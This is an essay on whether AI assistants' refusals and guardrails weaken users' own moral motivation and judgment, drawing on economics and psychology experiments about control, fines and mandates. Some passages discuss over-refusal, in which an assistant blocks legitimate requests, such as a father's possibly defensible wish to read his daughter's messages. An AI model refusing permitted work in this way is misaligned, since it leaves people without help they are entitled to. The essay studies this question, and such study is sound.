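# Do AI refusals and guardrails weaken users' own moral reasoning?

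## How outside control can change a person's own morality

The companies behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use rules, training and filters to keep them from giving help that could hurt someone. These limits are called guardrails, and a reply that declines all or part of a request on grounds of safety or ethics is called a refusal. Most debate about guardrails is about whether they prevent harm. A separate question is whether people become better or worse at wanting to do right, and at working out what is right, when an outside system keeps them from doing wrong.

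A father might ask an assistant how to read his fifteen-year-old daughter's messages without her finding out. If the assistant refuses, he might drop the idea, or he might feel accused and go to a search engine. The assistant could instead explain the method and add that she may stop trusting him if she discovers it. That warning is an ethical nudge, which steers a person towards an ethical choice but leaves the choice open. The assistant could also comply partially, by describing parental-control software in general terms without explaining how to hide it on her phone. If it answers in full, he might take the lack of any objection as a sign that nothing is wrong with his plan.

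A refusal could change the father's moral motivation, his moral judgment, or both. His moral motivation is his wish to act rightly for its own sake, apart from reward, penalty or obstacle, which here means whether he cares about his daughter's privacy. His moral judgment is his ability to work out what is right in this case, and the conclusion he reaches. If a stranger has been pressing her to meet, secretly reading her messages may be defensible, and a refusal would then be an over-refusal, which blocks a legitimate request. A father who gets a flat refusal may still care as much as ever but never weigh her privacy against her safety.

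So there are three separate outcomes: how people behave while a control is in place, how they behave after it is removed, and how well they reason. A control can succeed on the first and still fail on the other two.

### A control can work and still do damage

Crowding out is a fall in a person's own motivation that an outside incentive or control causes. Crowding in is a rise with the same kind of cause. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, a review of fifty economic experiments, split the effect of an incentive in two. The direct effect comes from changing what an action costs or pays. The indirect effect runs through the person's own motives:

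total effect = direct effect + effect on motivation

An invented example shows why the split matters. Suppose 100 parents could secretly read their child's messages, and 60 choose not to because they think it is wrong. A company then blocks the spying apps. By itself, the block would stop 25 of the other 40, so 85 parents would hold back. But suppose it also leads 10 of the original 60 to stop treating the matter as one of conscience, and those 10 find a way round the block. The total effect is 25 − 10 = 15, so 75 parents now hold back. That is a success if only behaviour is counted, but the number who hold back out of conscience has fallen from 60 to 50. If the company lifts the block and those 10 do not regain their moral objection, only 50 parents will hold back, fewer than at the start.

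If the block instead put off 30 conscientious parents, the total effect would be −5, and conduct would get worse immediately. If it put off nobody and convinced 5 parents whom it could not physically stop, 90 would hold back under the block and 65 after it was removed.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes put the motivational part into a formula. When there is an incentive of size s, the strength of a person's values is

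v = λ₀(1 + λ_c + sλ_m)

and with no incentive it is simply λ₀. The term λ_c is the effect of the incentive's mere presence, and λ_m is the effect of each further unit of it. Negative values mean crowding out. Because λ₀ multiplies everything, the people who cared most to begin with have the most to lose, and someone who never cared has nothing to crowd out. For refusals λ_c is probably the term to watch, since a refusal is either there or not.

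Real data can look just like the invented case. The review reanalyzes an experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala in which 192 German students chose how much to put into a common pot. With no bonus, a purely selfish player would have put in 25 units, and the students averaged 37. A large bonus for the top contributor raised the average to 53, but it also raised what a selfish player would put in to 50. Generosity, measured as the amount given beyond the selfish contribution, therefore fell from 12 units to 3.

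### Where the idea came from

In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* that paying for blood undermines the values that lead people to donate it. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) points out that he had no serious evidence. The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow, who reviewed the book, could see no reason why a higher price should bring in less blood.

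Evidence comes from psychology experiments that Edward Deci published as *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). In the first, 24 people assembled three-dimensional puzzles over three sessions. One group earned a dollar per puzzle in the second session only. During a break in the first and third sessions, an observer secretly timed how long people kept working on the puzzles when they could have read a magazine instead. After the money stopped, the group that had earned it spent much less time on the puzzles than before, while the other group's time fell by less. Praise did not have this effect in a later experiment. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019), who belong to the school of research that grew out of this work, acknowledge in *Beyond Reinforcement* that the first result was only marginally significant and that a leading journal would very likely reject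 the paper today.

Deci's explanation has held up better than his data. He argued that a reward has a controlling side, which makes people feel that something outside them causes what they do, and an informational side, which can make them feel competent. This explanation grew into self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of connection to others). According to the theory, these needs also govern internalisation, the process by which someone adopts a rule as their own and keeps it when nobody enforces it.

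Later, larger studies mostly support Deci's finding. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 studies and found that rewards for doing, finishing or doing well at a task lowered people's later motivation by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations. A rival analysis had concluded that the effect was largely a myth. Frey and Jegen agree with Deci, because that analysis left out nearly a fifth of the relevant studies as outliers and included boring tasks, in which people had no interest to lose.

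Puzzles have little to do with ethics, but Ryan and colleagues describe a more relevant experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello. When an adult dropped something, toddlers of about 20 months tried to help nearly 90 percent of the time. Those who then received a toy for helping later helped less than those who received praise or no response.

A refusal isn't a reward, but *Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) extends the theory from rewards to commands. It argues that any outside intervention crowds out people's own motivation if they experience it as controlling, and strengthens that motivation if they experience it as supportive. The economist Bruno Frey had used the idea in 1997 against David Hume's advice that in designing a government "every man ought to be supposed a knave". Frey replied that rules written for knaves crowd out the civic virtue of everyone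 else. *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues* (Frey, 2002) holds that a constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation but must still convey trust.

The supporting evidence is suggestive at best. Frey and colleagues report that in the Swiss cantons with the most direct democracy, the share of income that taxpayers hid was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons, while audits and fines had no reliable effect. But this is a correlation, and it compares cantons by their voting rights, not by how strict their rules are. *In defense of knavish constitutions*, a direct reply, argues that strict constraints cultivate virtue better than their absence does.

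### Routes to crowding out

Deci's work suggests that outside control can change a person's morality by reducing their autonomy. People who hold back freely can regard the restraint as their own. When a barrier also stops them, it explains the restraint just as well, and their own reasons start to seem unnecessary. Some people also feel reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. In the laboratory, economists have also found control aversion, in which people do less of what a controller wants than they would if left free. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think loss of autonomy may play a role in 25 percent of their fifty experiments.

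A control can also signal distrust. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days. Ten times as many firefighters as the year before called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and over the following year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. This is a single case, and the cancelled bonuses may explain some of the later increase. But Bowles and Polanía-Reyes find the same kind of reaction in 29 percent of the experiments they reviewed, in which people learn from the control what the controller thinks of them and respond to that.

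The most common route, at 49 percent, is a change in what people think the situation is about. Researchers in fifteen societies had one player divide money with a passive recipient, then added an onlooker who could pay to fine a stingy divider. Gifts rose significantly in only two of the societies and fell in four. Christians and Muslims gave 23 percent more than people outside the world religions when there was no onlooker, but adding one shrank this religious effect to 7 percent of its original size. The threat of a fine seems to have made players treat the choice as a matter of money rather than decency, much as a well-known fine for late parents did at day-care centres.

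AI raises a possibility that none of these experiments tested. If an assistant usually refuses bad requests, its users may come to think that whatever it agrees to do must be fine. The father who gets his instructions without comment could draw that conclusion, and the better the guardrails are in general, the more reasonable it would be.

People who never have to make moral decisions may get worse at making them, a worry that philosophers discuss as moral deskilling. This loss of practice would affect their judgment rather than their motivation. The fifty experiments measure money and effort, so they provide little evidence about it.

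In 18 percent of cases, the experiments offer evidence that a change in motivation can outlast the control. One of them tested a compulsory minimum contribution, which is closer to a refusal than a bonus or fine is. Andrew Reeson and John Tisdell had 98 Australian students contribute to a common fund after reading that everyone would gain if all contributed. Reading this was enough to raise giving dramatically. The experimenters then made a minimum contribution compulsory for four rounds. Giving rose while the minimum was in force, then fell to 20 percent below its earlier level once the minimum was removed.

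### Routes to crowding in

Controls can also strengthen people's own motives, as Bowles and Polanía-Reyes find in 31 percent of the experiments. One way they do this is by informing people about harm. In 2002 Ireland put a small tax on plastic bags after a substantial publicity campaign, and within two weeks their use had fallen by 94 percent. The tax seems to have reminded people of the harm bags do to others. Similarly, when Colombian villagers played a game about sharing a natural resource, a small fine for taking too much made them more restrained than the money at stake could explain. Raising the fine changed almost nothing, which suggests that it worked more as a message than as a deterrent.

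People also treat a control as a sign of what others think is right. When players in a group spend their own money to fine free riders, the free riders contribute more afterwards, even when the punishers will never meet them again and cannot profit. Verbal disapproval alone also raises contributions. But a private chat has no peers in it, so an assistant's objection has this effect only if the user thinks it reflects other people's views and not just company policy.

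The remaining route is assurance that others will cooperate too. Students at Hokkaido University cooperated more once they knew that others would be punished for not cooperating, even though they faced no punishment themselves. They were apparently willing to do their part but afraid of being the only ones. An AI refusal could give that assurance only if users believed that everyone else would be refused too, and anyone who knows of a more permissive model has reason to doubt that.

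These percentages overlap because one experiment can fit several routes, and the reviewers often had to judge which ones applied. The review lists all fifty experiments under some form of crowding, so the figures cannot show how often a control leaves motivation unchanged. Nearly all the games also involve sharing or cooperation, where there is goodwill to lose. It seems safe to conclude that both effects are real and that crowding out is more common in such games, but these figures don't show how often either happens when a chatbot refuses a request.

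### Four questions to ask of every case

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes conclude that whether a control weakens or strengthens a person's own morality depends on what the control means to that person. Four questions help to identify that meaning and to check whether a study could have detected any weakening.

1. Who controls? Fines from peers who gain nothing tend to work well, and fines from someone who profits by them sometimes backfire. An AI company is not a peer, and it has interests of its own.
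2. Does the controller give a reason? The Irish shoppers had heard one before they paid the tax.
3. Has the person done anything to earn suspicion? Frey's complaint about rules for knaves is that honest people have to live under them too.
4. Did anyone measure anything after the control ended? Without that, a researcher would see the 75 parents who hold back under the block and miss the 50 who would hold back without it.

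## Restricting people in a payment game: when control reads as distrust

Most research on control aversion builds on a simple payment game. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) had students play it once, in anonymous pairs. One student, the agent, starts with 120 units of money, and the other, the principal, starts with none. The agent gives the principal x units and keeps 120 − x. The experimenters double the gift, so the principal receives 2x. An agent who cares only about money gives nothing, while one who wants an equal split gives 40, which leaves each player with 80.

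Before the agent chose a gift, the principal could leave him free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 units, depending on the group. Each agent named two gifts, one for each case, so the researchers could compare the same person's gifts with and without the restriction.

The minimum rules out only the smallest gifts. Someone who would freely give 30 can still give 30 under a minimum of 10, so if he gives less, he is reacting to the restriction itself. Well-meaning users are in much the same position, since guardrails mostly block things they would never have done.

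Many agents did give less. In *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018) recalculated the averages from the original data. A minimum of 5 lowered the average gift by 12.9 units, and a minimum of 10 lowered it by 5.5. A minimum of 20 lowered it by only 1.3 units, which could easily be chance.

Falk and Kosfeld describe the ten-unit version most fully in an earlier paper, *Distrust* (2004). Its 72 agents gave 23.0 units on average when free and 17.5 when restricted. Of these agents, 57 percent gave less when restricted. Another 18 percent were purely selfish, giving nothing when free and only the minimum when restricted. Most of the rest gave about the same either way.

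Most principals seem to have anticipated this, because 71 percent chose not to impose the minimum. Those who imposed it expected an average gift of 19.4 units, and those who did not expected 25.7. Both groups got roughly what they expected, so the suspicious principals could believe they had been right to distrust people.

When Falk and Kosfeld asked agents whether a minimum signals distrust, 86 percent agreed, including 38 of the 41 who had given less because of it. The question contained the word "distrust", which may have prompted some of that agreement. In the 2006 paper, most agents who reacted badly said they felt both distrusted and limited in their choice.

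Another 36 agents faced a minimum of 10 set by the rules rather than by the principal, who would get the money. Their median gift was 20 units, compared with 10 from agents whose principals had chosen the same minimum. The students seem to have minded the principal's belief that a minimum was necessary, not the minimum itself.

Falk and Kosfeld illustrate the point with the memoirs of David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard. In the late 1930s he worked for General Electric, which closely guarded its tool bins to stop employees from stealing. Many employees responded by taking tools whenever they could. Packard left the bins open at his own company.

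### When a restriction pays

The control-averse agents' median gifts were 30 units when free and 12 when restricted. Suppose that a principal might meet either a willing agent who behaves like that or a selfish one who gives 0 when free and 10 when forced. Because the experimenters double every gift, imposing the minimum costs her 2 × (30 − 12) = 36 units with the willing agent and gains her 2 × (10 − 0) = 20 with the selfish one. If p is the share of willing agents, the minimum pays when

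36p < 20(1 − p)

which means that p must be below 20/56, or about 36 percent. In the real experiment 57 percent of agents were control-averse, and principals who imposed the minimum lost money on average.

The sum has the same two parts that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes find in incentives generally. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, write them out for this game. If m is the minimum, and the agent gives f when free and r when restricted, then the change in the principal's income is

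2(r − f) = 2 × max(m − f, 0) + 2 × (r − max(m, f))

The first term on the right is the direct effect. The second is the agent's psychological reaction, which economists call a hidden cost of control when it is negative. For the willing agent, the direct effect is 0 and the reaction is −36. For the selfish agent, the direct effect is 20 and the reaction is 0.

This also explains why low minimums did so badly. Under a minimum of 5, a willing agent can drop from 30 to 5, which costs the principal 50, while she gains only 10 from a selfish agent. In that worst case, the minimum raises her expected income only if fewer than one in six agents are willing. Under a minimum of 20, a willing agent can cost her at most 20 and she gains 40 from a selfish one, so the minimum raises her expected income as long as fewer than two thirds of agents are willing.

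A weak restriction can therefore offend people as much as a strong one while achieving much less. A refusal may be weak in this sense if the father can get round it with a search engine. If he could not get the help elsewhere, the refusal at least prevents the harm, however he feels about it.

Imposing a minimum can make generous agents give less even when the principal gains overall. If only 20 percent of agents are willing to give without being required to, the principal gains by imposing a minimum of 10, but those 20 percent cut their gifts from 30 to 12.

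### Weaker results in later experiments

Other researchers have found the same reaction, but in fewer people. In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the five- and ten-unit versions four times with 476 students. Some agents again gave less when restricted, but the losses were usually too small to cancel the gains from restricting selfish agents. According to Burdin and colleagues, between 41 and 45 percent of agents in the ten-unit repetitions gave less when restricted. In their own repetition in Massachusetts, 42 percent did, and they could not show that principals gained or lost overall. About two in five is probably a better estimate than the majority Falk and Kosfeld found.

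In the repetitions, what people said also differed from what they did. The students answered Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire about imagined workplaces and, like the original respondents, said they would feel less motivated under a controlling boss than under a trusting one. Yet control did much less damage in their game than in the original. To find out why, the researchers had 228 more students play for a flat fee, so that giving cost them nothing. This time the hidden costs of control outweighed the gains. One possible reason is that people are more generous with imaginary money, so they have more generosity to withdraw when they are controlled.

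Surveys that ask people how they would react to a refusal may therefore exaggerate the harm, because someone can sincerely report that a restriction would put them off and then behave almost as well as before.

### Punishing distrust or rewarding trust

Falk and Kosfeld's agents mentioned both distrust and lost autonomy, and the original game cannot separate the two. Burdin and colleagues tried to separate them by adding a third player, who decided whether to impose the ten-unit minimum. This player received a flat five dollars and so gained nothing from the agent's gift. If agents dislike losing autonomy, they should give less under the minimum whoever imposes it. But if they are reciprocating, answering good or bad treatment in kind, they have no reason to give the principal less because of the third player's decision.

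Only 4 percent of the 53 agents gave less when the third player restricted them, compared with 42 percent when the principal did. Agents who scored high on a standard questionnaire about how much they wanted autonomy were also no more likely to react badly. Burdin and colleagues conclude that autonomy does not explain the effect in this game.

Burdin and colleagues also argue, contrary to Falk and Kosfeld, that agents were rewarding trust rather than punishing distrust. Restricted agents gave about the same whoever had restricted them, with 17.5 units under the principal's minimum and 18.0 under the third player's. Agents left free gave 21.2 units if the principal had made that choice and 12.9 if the third player had.

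The evidence does not settle the dispute. Falk and Kosfeld's agents gave more when the rules set a minimum than when the principal imposed the same one, which looks like a reaction against control. The rival reading depends on the Massachusetts comparison of agents left free, which only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044). The difference between the two tests could also matter, because the third player chose to restrict people, whereas no one made that choice in Falk and Kosfeld's extra game.

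If people punish distrust, an AI assistant loses goodwill each time it refuses a harmless request. If they instead reward trust, a refusal only misses a chance to gain goodwill, which the assistant might earn by visibly leaving the decision to the user, as an ethical nudge does.

In the original game, though, the controller also benefits from good behaviour, so an agent can punish the principal for her distrust by giving her less. The father cannot do that to an assistant, because his daughter gains or loses by his decision. The third-player version is closer to a refusal, and there the minimum raised the average gift from 12.9 to 18.0 units with hardly any backlash. That is fairly good news for guardrails. The match is still imperfect, because the third player had no stake, while an AI company has a reputation to protect.

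### Restrictions with a visible purpose

Whether people take offence also depends on why they think someone is restricting them. Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, begin with a model in which the agent wants to avoid letting the principal down. His satisfaction is

u = 120 − x − θ × max(0, 2(μ − x))

where μ is the gift that he thinks she expects and θ is his sensitivity to guilt. If θ is above one half, each unit that he holds back below μ saves him 1 and costs him more than 1 in guilt. Giving more than μ costs him money and spares him no guilt. So he gives exactly what he thinks she expects.

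Suppose the agent thinks the principal expects him to give 30 when she leaves him free to choose. If she imposes a minimum of 10, he may conclude that she now expects only about 12, and so he gives 12. Schnedler and Vadovic call control legitimate when it does not lower his idea of what she expects. On this account, the agent gives less because he thinks the standard has dropped, not because he is angry or less conscientious. A refusal could do harm in the same way, by suggesting to users that nobody expected better of them.

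Schnedler and Vadovic tested two conditions that might make control legitimate, using students in Mannheim. In the ordinary game, 37 percent of agents gave less under a minimum of 10 than without one. In a second version, the principal had an even chance of facing a computer program that always gave as little as it could. The minimum then protected her against the program and implied little about the human agent, and only 9 percent gave less. A third version kept the same possible payoffs, but the principal started with 20 units and the agent could take some or all of them. A minimum there prevented theft, and 11 percent gave less.

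This supports the idea that people mind a restriction less when it isn't aimed at them or when it protects what belongs to someone else. It does not prove that they judged the restriction legitimate, because they weren't asked. Each version had only 33 to 36 pairs. In the two new versions, only a third of agents gave more than the minimum when unrestricted, so at most a third could have cut their gifts in response to the restriction.

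Agents may also have reacted less because they expected the restriction. Principals imposed the minimum in 32 of 33 cases when the program might be playing, compared with 23 of 33 in the ordinary game, and every agent in the program version expected it. Schnedler and Vadovic acknowledge this possibility, noting that a restriction everybody expects reveals little about what the principal thinks.

Either explanation favours consistent guardrails. Users have little reason to take a refusal personally if they know the assistant turns down that request from everyone, but they may well do so if it helps some people and refuses others. They should also take a refusal less personally when it protects a third person, as refusals often do. But the father may think that he is the one protecting his daughter, and the theft version doesn't show how people react when they disagree about who needs protection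 from whom.

### Growing up under control

The reaction seems to be partly learned. In *State Coercion and Control Aversion*, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) had 721 working-age East and West Germans play a repeated version of the game online. The researchers expected people who had lived under the East German state, with its secret police and demand for conformity, to have grown used to control.

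West Germans reacted against the minimum more often than East Germans, but those who reacted did so about equally strongly in both groups. The difference was statistically significant only among people born before 1980. People who had moved between East and West still reacted like those from the part they had left. This makes it more likely that living under the regime shaped their reaction, although the two regions may already have differed before 1945.

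Users who grow up with guardrails may likewise come to mind them less. That would not show whether the guardrails had helped or harmed their morals. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer were surprised to find that East and West Germans gave about the same when the principal left them free. Decades of heavy state control had apparently not made East Germans less generous when nobody was forcing them. This is a crude test, because the East German state enforced obedience rather than generosity, and a game with strangers captures only a little of anyone's character. Still, if long control simply wore away people's own motives, we would expect the two groups to have differed.

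### Control by a machine

If a restriction offends people because it reveals a low opinion of them, it should offend them less when it comes from something they don't think has opinions. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, tested this with 244 agents in an online experiment. The agents dragged sliders to their midpoints for five rounds of 90 seconds, and each correct slider earned the agent and the principal 12 points each. In each round either the principal or an algorithm decided whether to require a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the group. An agent who missed the minimum earned nothing for that round.

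Agents placed about 2.4 more sliders when a human principal imposed a minimum than when she did not, on an average of around 28. Control by the algorithm made no measurable difference. But the difference between the two effects was only borderline significant (p = 0.058), and the researchers found no effect of control in their preplanned analysis of the first round alone.

Restricted agents did equally well under a person and under the algorithm. The gap came from the unrestricted agents, who tended to do worse when a person had left them alone than when the algorithm had. Burdin and colleagues found the opposite, a reward for trust.

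Afterwards, each agent received 100 points and could send any of them to the same principal. The experimenters tripled whatever the agent sent, and the principal chose how much to return. Agents who had been controlled were less likely to send anything. The paper's abstract links this loss of trust to human control, but its tests found no difference between agents controlled by a person and those controlled by the algorithm. So handing the decision to an algorithm did not clearly protect the principal from losing the agent's trust. If the same holds for chatbots, a user who resents a refusal may come to trust the company less, even if he sees the assistant as just a machine.

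Agents' stated motivation again didn't match their behavior. They worked harder when a person controlled them than when she left them free, but rated their motivation lower, at 3.4 rather than 4.0 on a five-point scale. With the algorithm, the two ratings were almost identical. People apparently resent a machine's restrictions less, or at least report less resentment.

These results are only loosely relevant to refusals. The agents were earning money for themselves, so their effort is a poor measure of moral motivation. Agents who missed the minimum lost their pay, so the restriction was closer to a fine than to a refusal. The algorithm was also a random draw, although the agents did not know that. A chatbot refuses in response to what a particular person has written, so that person has more reason to feel judged.

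### An AI that judges

People can be judged without being restricted, as when an evaluator rates what they have freely done. A refusal usually involves both, since the assistant withholds something and implies a judgment about the request.

Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, studied evaluation alone. They recruited 1,491 American volunteers to write messages asking people to donate to a food bank. They told some volunteers that a group of people would rate their message and others that an AI would. Among volunteers who cared less about food shortages, those who expected an AI rating spent 36 to 40 seconds (12 to 14 percent) less on the message. Those who cared more worked just as long either way.

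Crowding out should reduce effort most among the most committed people. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite a field experiment by Holger Herz and Christian Zihlmann in which monitoring did reduce performance most among the most intrinsically motivated workers. The volunteers mainly doubted that the AI could recognise a good message, and this doubt explained much more of the lost effort than any feeling that the AI was unfair or opaque. Telling them that it would look for sympathetic and relatable writing did not help. So the less committed volunteers probably made less effort because they saw little point in polishing a message for an AI they thought couldn't judge it well, not because they had lost the wish to do good.

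A week later, the volunteers learned how their messages had scored and could write a slogan for no pay. Among volunteers told they had scored below the median, those rated by the AI put in less effort than those rated by humans, but the difference was statistically significant only for volunteers who had not been offered a bonus in the first task. A refusal is also bad news from an AI, and users who think the AI is a poor judge may discount the refusal.

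Earlier research found that people are reluctant to let AI make moral decisions, but they have more confidence in it when it applies a rule that others have already made. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, call this moral compliance, and give a chatbot's refusal of a forbidden request as one example. Across five studies of compliance, consumers rated AI more favourably than humans in the same role because they suspected it less of ulterior motives. This fits the mild reaction to Burdin and colleagues' third player, who also had nothing to gain. But it is easier to approve of an AI that upholds rules than to be refused by one, and the studies measured ratings, which have already proved an unreliable guide to how people behave under control.

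Many refusals also go beyond applying a rule. A developer may have a clear policy against helping people spy on adults, but decent people disagree about whether the father may spy on his daughter to protect her, and an assistant that refuses to help him takes a side.

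## A day-care fine and German mandates: rules imposed on the public

In the payment games, one stranger restricts another for a few minutes. Public fines and bans apply to everybody for months or years, which gives them more time to change what people think they owe each other. The best-known test took place in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents had to collect their children by 4 p.m. When they came late, a teacher stayed with the children for no extra pay.

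Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late arrivals at ten day-care centres for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then posted a notice that anyone more than ten minutes late would be fined 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child, added to the monthly bill. The other four changed nothing. After twelve weeks, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

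| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

After the fine began, lateness climbed for three or four weeks, settled at about double its old level, and stayed there after the fine ended. The last rise, from 16.4 to 18.7, could be due to chance.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse. The fine turned it into a service with a price, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they like. The price was also reasonable, since parents rarely came after half past four and a babysitter would have charged 7.50 to 10 shekels for that half-hour. The managers gave no reason in the notice except that some parents had been late, and they did not mention the teachers.

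This explains the rise but not why parents kept coming late after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini explain that with a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", but admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

Their other explanation does not involve morals. Suppose a father cares only about his own convenience and does not know how the owner will react if he is late too often. A strict owner would expel his child, while a mild one can only fine him. A fine will not deter him if being late is worth more to him than the fine. Until the owner announces a fine, the risk of expulsion holds him back. Once she announces it, he concludes that she is mild, because a strict owner would have done something worse. Cancelling the fine does not make her look strict again, so he keeps coming late.

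Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation. The Haifa fine is therefore good evidence that a control can backfire and that the damage can continue after the control is removed, but much weaker evidence that the parents' sense of obligation declined.

### Doubts and later tests

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, who knows Israel well, found the result hard to believe and looked into how the researchers had collected the data. He complained, in remarks quoted by the economics website Econlib in 2005, that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers.

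Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) responded in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* with a new experiment at ten centres whose managers had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness again rose under a 10-shekel fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The finding has therefore been replicated once, though only by the same researchers and in a brief report.

This time they also tracked individual families, and lateness increased most among those who had often been late before the fine. If the fine had weakened parents' sense of duty, the increase should have been largest among the most punctual families, who presumably felt that duty most strongly. It looks more as if parents who already wanted extra time learned that it was cheap. But the pattern isn't decisive, since a parent who is often late because of a long commute may still feel sorry about it.

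A laboratory experiment gives better evidence that a fine can change the moral meaning of an act. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance to do a task, and anyone who failed to do it left a partner with extra work. Some could break the agreement for free, and others had to pay the partner a small or a proportionate fine. On average the fines made no difference, but they made more selfish people keep the agreement more often and people who cared more about others keep it less often.

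When the fine went to the experimenter instead, the second group kept the agreement more often than with no fine. The partner received nothing, so nobody could think they were paying for the partner's extra work. This supports the idea that a fine does damage when it looks like a fair exchange. The Haifa fine went to the owner, not to the teachers who stayed late, but parents may not have thought about that.

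Other evidence fits the theory less well. *Fee vs Fine* reports an experiment in which a penalty for taking money led some people to take more and others to stop. A fee got more people to stop than a fine did, and it did no more harm among the rest. If people behaved worse whenever a penalty resembled a price, the fee should have done worse than the fine.

### Why a refusal is not a price

The most famous explanation of the Haifa result, that parents treated the fine as a price, hardly applies to refusals. A price leaves people free to choose, while a prohibition takes the choice away, or tries to. The father who wants to read his daughter's messages cannot pay a small penalty for the assistant's help and feel that he has made up for it.

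The other explanation might apply to AI refusals. The Haifa parents behaved better when they did not know what would happen if they went too far. Someone who tries a dubious request on a chatbot and gets a polite refusal learns that nothing worse happens, and that he can reword the request without penalty. He may then try more often, even though his morals have not changed.

Another weakness of prohibitions is that they make people feel controlled, which prices may not do. Bowles told Mother Jones that "people don't feel like they are being controlled by a higher price." He and Katrin Schmelz have asked Germans over several years how they feel about being controlled.

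### Vaccination by choice or by order

For *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, Schmelz and Bowles (2022) surveyed about 4,000 Germans in each of three rounds, in spring 2020, autumn 2020 and May 2021. 2,018 people took part in all three rounds. The researchers asked how far people would agree to get vaccinated if the government strongly recommended it but left it voluntary, and if the government made it compulsory and checked compliance. Answers ran from 0 (not at all) to 4 (fully), and 0 or 1 counted as opposition.

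Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, surveyed 2,018 people in Germany in three rounds. Opposition to voluntary vaccination fell from 20 percent to 18 and then to 12, while opposition to compulsory vaccination rose from 29 percent to 43 and then fell to 32. The rise is surprising because the epidemic was getting much worse, with daily infections in Germany up about fifteenfold between the first two rounds. Over the same months, full agreement with compulsory vaccination dropped from 44 to 28 percent. Agreement with voluntary vaccination barely changed, so people had not simply turned against the vaccine.

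Many people changed their minds about voluntary vaccination, and only 3.3 percent opposed it in all three rounds. By comparison, 16.5 percent opposed compulsory vaccination in all three, though three quarters of them had been willing to get vaccinated voluntarily in at least one round. An early mandate might have turned passing doubt into lasting opposition. Careless answers could make both figures too low, but when Schmelz and Bowles allow for them, consistent opposition is still about five times as common for compulsory vaccination as for voluntary vaccination.

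Trust made a large difference, especially when vaccination was compulsory. People who trusted the government, science and the media were more willing to get vaccinated, whether it was voluntary or compulsory. *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (Schmelz, 2021), which covers only the first round, likewise found that enforcement put people off less if they trusted the government.

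Trusting people may differ from others in many ways, so Schmelz and Bowles also tracked the same people over time. Those who lost trust between the first two rounds were more likely to turn against compulsion. But this link was less than a third as strong as the link found by comparing different people, and average trust stayed high, so falling trust cannot explain most of the new opposition.

In the surveys, people who described themselves as more willing to help others were also keener on voluntary vaccination, but no keener on compulsory vaccination. Compulsion seems to have removed the moral motivation that altruism had added.

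By late July 2021, 73 percent of German adults had received at least one dose of a Covid vaccine. Schmelz and Bowles estimate that a mandate at that point would have had little net effect on the attitudes of the rest. Most of the people whose willingness a mandate could have reduced had already been vaccinated, although the government would need them to be willing again for boosters. AI guardrails, by contrast, apply to everyone from the first conversation, including people who would have behaved well anyway.

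### Climate rules

Vaccination is a single decision about one's own body. In April 2022 Schmelz and Bowles asked 3,306 Germans the same pair of questions about five everyday habits: heating the living room to no more than 21°C, eating less meat, keeping cars out of city centres, giving up short flights and avoiding products with a large carbon footprint. They report the results in *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (2026).

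Most people agreed to each of these if it was voluntary, and far fewer if the government enforced it. For heating, the share who agreed fully or mostly fell from 63 to 25 percent, and the share who did not agree at all rose from 11 to 43 percent. So at least 38 of every 63 people who agreed to a voluntary limit, or three in five, did not agree to an enforced one. The proportion would be higher if some people accepted only the enforced limit.

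Schmelz and Bowles measure the "cost of control" as the average drop in agreement when a measure is enforced rather than voluntary. It was 52 percent larger for the climate rules than for five Covid rules on vaccination, masks, travel, social contacts and a tracing app. People who were more altruistic again agreed more readily when they had a choice and reacted more strongly against enforcement.

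The best predictor of a bad reaction was the feeling that a rule "restricts my freedom". Fewer than half of people felt this about any of the rules, from 25 percent for the rule on short flights to 48 percent for the one on meat. The rule on short flights also provoked the fewest bad reactions, perhaps because Germans can usually take a train instead.

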